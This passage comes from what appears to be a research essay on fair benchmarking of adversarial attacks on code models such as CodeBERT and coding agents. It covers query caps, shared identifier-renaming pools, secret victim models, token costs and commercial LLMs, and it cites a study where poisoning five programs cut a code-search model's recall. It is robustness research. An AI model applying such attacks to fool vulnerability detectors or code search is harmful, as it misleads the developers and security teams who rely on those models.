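| Failures that reached the cap | 0 | 80 | 130 |
| Seconds per function | 31 | 143 | 181 |

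A higher cap would not help Quick, but it might help the other two. Testers can also use the log to check whether the attacks break the same functions. Suppose Quick and Thorough both succeed on 80 functions, Quick alone on 10 and Thorough alone on 40. If the two attacks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons, so Thorough's lead at 2,000 calls is very unlikely to be chance. Running both attacks would still break 130 functions, ten more than Thorough alone.

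### How close existing studies come

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveyed 20 recent black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that new papers often omitted comparisons with other leading attacks. It proposed a framework for deciding when success rates from different papers are comparable, based on the conditions each attack had to meet. Researchers can usually limit every image attack to the same numerical distance from the original image. Code has no equally natural measure of distance, so a shared pool matters more.

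The table shows how four comparisons measure up to some of the proposed conditions.

| Condition | Yoo and colleagues (2020) | Du and colleagues (2023) | Duan and colleagues (2026) | Yang, He and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same victims and inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, where each attack could run | In the main comparison |
| Shared candidate pool | Yes | Same number of candidates, different names | No | No |
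| One cap per input | Yes, for the curves | No | No | No, but equal total calls in one test |
| Failures in the average query count | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Repeated runs | None mentioned | None mentioned | Three | Ten |

Yoo and colleagues' study of text best meets the conditions that separate the search from the pool, while the 2026 code studies do better on repeated runs. Du and colleagues also released their experimental results with their code. If those results include the calls for each program, they are close to the log proposed here.

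Two other studies cover parts of the problem. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) tests ALERT, BeamAttack, MHM and a word-ranking attack on the same fine-tuned models for clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarization, and separately measures the quality of the altered programs with seven metrics. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) sorts changes by size (character, word or sentence) and by location (task description, comment or code). A benchmark could use these categories to state what an attacker may change, especially when the victim model receives instructions as well as code.

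### When the candidate pool is the new idea

A fair protocol would run every search algorithm with every pool of names, because a single shared pool could remove the main contribution of an attack that uses a better source of names. In the earlier example, an old attack succeeds on 30% of programs and a new one on 50%. If the old search reached 47% with the new pool, and the new search reached 33% with the old pool, nearly all the improvement would come from the names. The new attack would still be stronger, but there would be little evidence that its search algorithm was better.

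Testing a new search method in each rival's original candidate pool, as Maheshwary and colleagues did, prevents looser rules from giving it an advantage. A fully crossed comparison would also test the rival search methods in one another's pools.

Some attacks are hard to divide this way. STRIKE makes its structural changes in three stages, each starting from the best program found in the previous one, so the code given to the language model depends on earlier search results. STRIKE's pool of names is easier to share, because Duan and colleagues build it from sampled programs before the renaming search starts. For the structural stages, researchers could generate rewrites of each original block in advance, though this would be a somewhat different attack. They should report the original version of STRIKE separately as a complete system and not use it to decide which search algorithm is best.

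### Tuning attacks to the benchmark

If a benchmark uses the same victim models and programs for years, researchers will learn which settings work on them. An attack could then improve its score without becoming better at finding errors in other models. Researchers should choose settings on separate programs, as Maheshwary and colleagues did for two settings of their search, and give the older attacks an equal chance to adjust theirs.

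Testing on new data gives some protection. Yang, He and colleagues kept HogVul's settings fixed and tested it on functions from OpenSSL and NGINX, two projects absent from their other datasets. The success rates were:

| Victim | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 68.40% | 83.51% | 95.79% |
| CodeBERT | 48.40% | 71.70% | 89.94% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 59.44% | 35.56% | 91.11% |

HogVul stayed ahead on the new projects, which is evidence that its advantage isn't limited to the original data. The researchers conclude that ALERT and DIP both got much worse there. But DIP's success rates against CodeT5 and CodeBERT were higher than on any of the three main datasets, and only its result against GraphCodeBERT fell sharply. Which of these two older attacks does better still depends on the victim model.

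A stricter test would keep some victim models secret. An organizer could train new models, publish only hashes of their weights, and then run attack code that researchers submit. After scoring, the organizer would release the weights so that anyone could check them against the hashes. The next round would need new secret models.

### The cost of running everything again

A benchmark that tests five attacks on nine victims, with 1,000 programs per victim and a cap of 2,000 calls per attack on each program, would make at most 90 million calls, fewer than Du and colleagues made. At 0.15 seconds per call, those calls would take about 156 days on one machine, or around a week on 24 such machines. With 1,000 programs, each success rate would have a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points.

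Crossing five pools with five search algorithms would multiply the work by five, and repeated seeds would add more. Researchers could run the full cross on two or three victim models and test only the complete attacks on the rest. An ordinary search wouldn't need a separate run for each query cap, because a log of up to 2,000 calls contains the results at 100 and 500.

This shortcut doesn't work perfectly for every attack. HogVul starts with broad exploration and narrows its search later, on a schedule set by its planned number of iterations. Cutting a long run short would leave out the narrow stage, so HogVul might do better if its schedule were set for 100 calls from the start. An attack like this should also run once at each small cap that matters.

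Lv and colleagues designed BufferSearch to learn from earlier inputs, so later inputs can take fewer calls than the first ones. It would also learn more slowly with a lower query cap. Researchers should run such an attack with several random input orders and repeat the whole sequence at each reported cap. An attack that starts afresh on every program doesn't need either precaution.

One objection to any common budget is that an attack may work as intended only with its original settings. For this reason, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the safety rules of language models, keeps each attack's published configuration and plots success against average tokens per query. A benchmark of code attacks can plot the result from the original settings as an extra point beside the curves that compare attacks at equal budgets. Readers can then see how closely the researchers reproduced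 the published attack.

### Newer victims and released attacks

Results on CodeBERT, released in 2020, may not apply to the models people use now. A benchmark should still include CodeBERT to connect new experiments to older ones, but it also needs newer victim models. The code authorship study found that larger models, including Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, were more vulnerable to its attacks, so newer or larger models aren't necessarily harder to fool.

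For a coding agent, the victim also includes the software that lets the model read files, edit code and run commands. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B with two such systems. The researchers randomly rewrote code repositories without changing their behaviour, then asked the agents to resolve software issues. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen was among the most robust models with mini-SWE-agent, but the most fragile with OpenCode. A benchmark should therefore fix and publish the surrounding software along with the model.

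Random rewrites measure something different from a query-based attack, because they don't use the agent's answers to find a version on which it does worse. They are a good first test for agents, since each call may involve a whole attempt at repairing a repository. If the budget allowed, a tester could add a search limited to a small number of queries.

Publishing successful attacks could also help people misuse them. Wang and colleagues found that altering five of the 500 programs in a collection cut a commercial code-search model's Recall@1, the rate at which the correct program ranked first, by 62.8%. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing call counts and outcomes for every program while limiting access to the altered code. Others could then recalculate the curves, but they would still need the programs to check validity independently.

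### Commercial language models

Commercial models make several of these conditions harder to meet. If a provider returns only text, score-based attacks can't run in their original form. Researchers could estimate a probability by repeating the same query many times, but each repeat should count as a call. Comparing label-only attacks separately is better than letting some attacks use probabilities that a real attacker couldn't see.

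The provider may also change a model whose weights it doesn't publish. Researchers can't hash such a model, so they should record the version name, the dates, the prompt and all the settings. They should alternate between attacks so that one doesn't get an older version of the model and another a newer one. They should also send the same set of unaltered programs at the start, during the experiment and at the end. If the answers change, the attacks may have been run against different models.

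Random answers create a more serious counting problem. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer on an unaltered program 5% of the time, independently on each call. After 100 calls, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer would seem to succeed almost every time, even if its changes had no effect.

A researcher can address this by setting a stricter success criterion. A program might be eligible only if the model answers correctly in at least nine of ten calls before the attack. When the search finds a possible success, ten new calls on the altered program could test whether the model is wrong at least eight times. If the error rate were still 5%, the program would pass this test by chance about twice in a billion tries. The confirmation calls should count towards the cap, and a search that fails the test should continue. Researchers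 can choose other thresholds, but every attack should use the same ones.

Call counts are also a poor measure of price when the provider charges by token. An attack that inserts code makes each later request longer, while renaming may barely change request length. Researchers should therefore report input and output tokens separately, including any reasoning tokens that the provider bills. A failed attack that sends 500 tokens in each of 2,000 calls uses a million input tokens, and repeating it on 1,000 programs would use a billion.

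Price can limit a study even when it involves no search. The code authorship researchers decided that DeepSeek's paid interface was impractical for generating altered versions of 114,016 programs. A benchmark could use a smaller random sample and a cap of 50 or 100 calls for commercial models, then test the same attacks on open models at the higher cap. The open-model results would show which attacks benefit from a larger budget, but only the commercial results would be direct evidence about those models.
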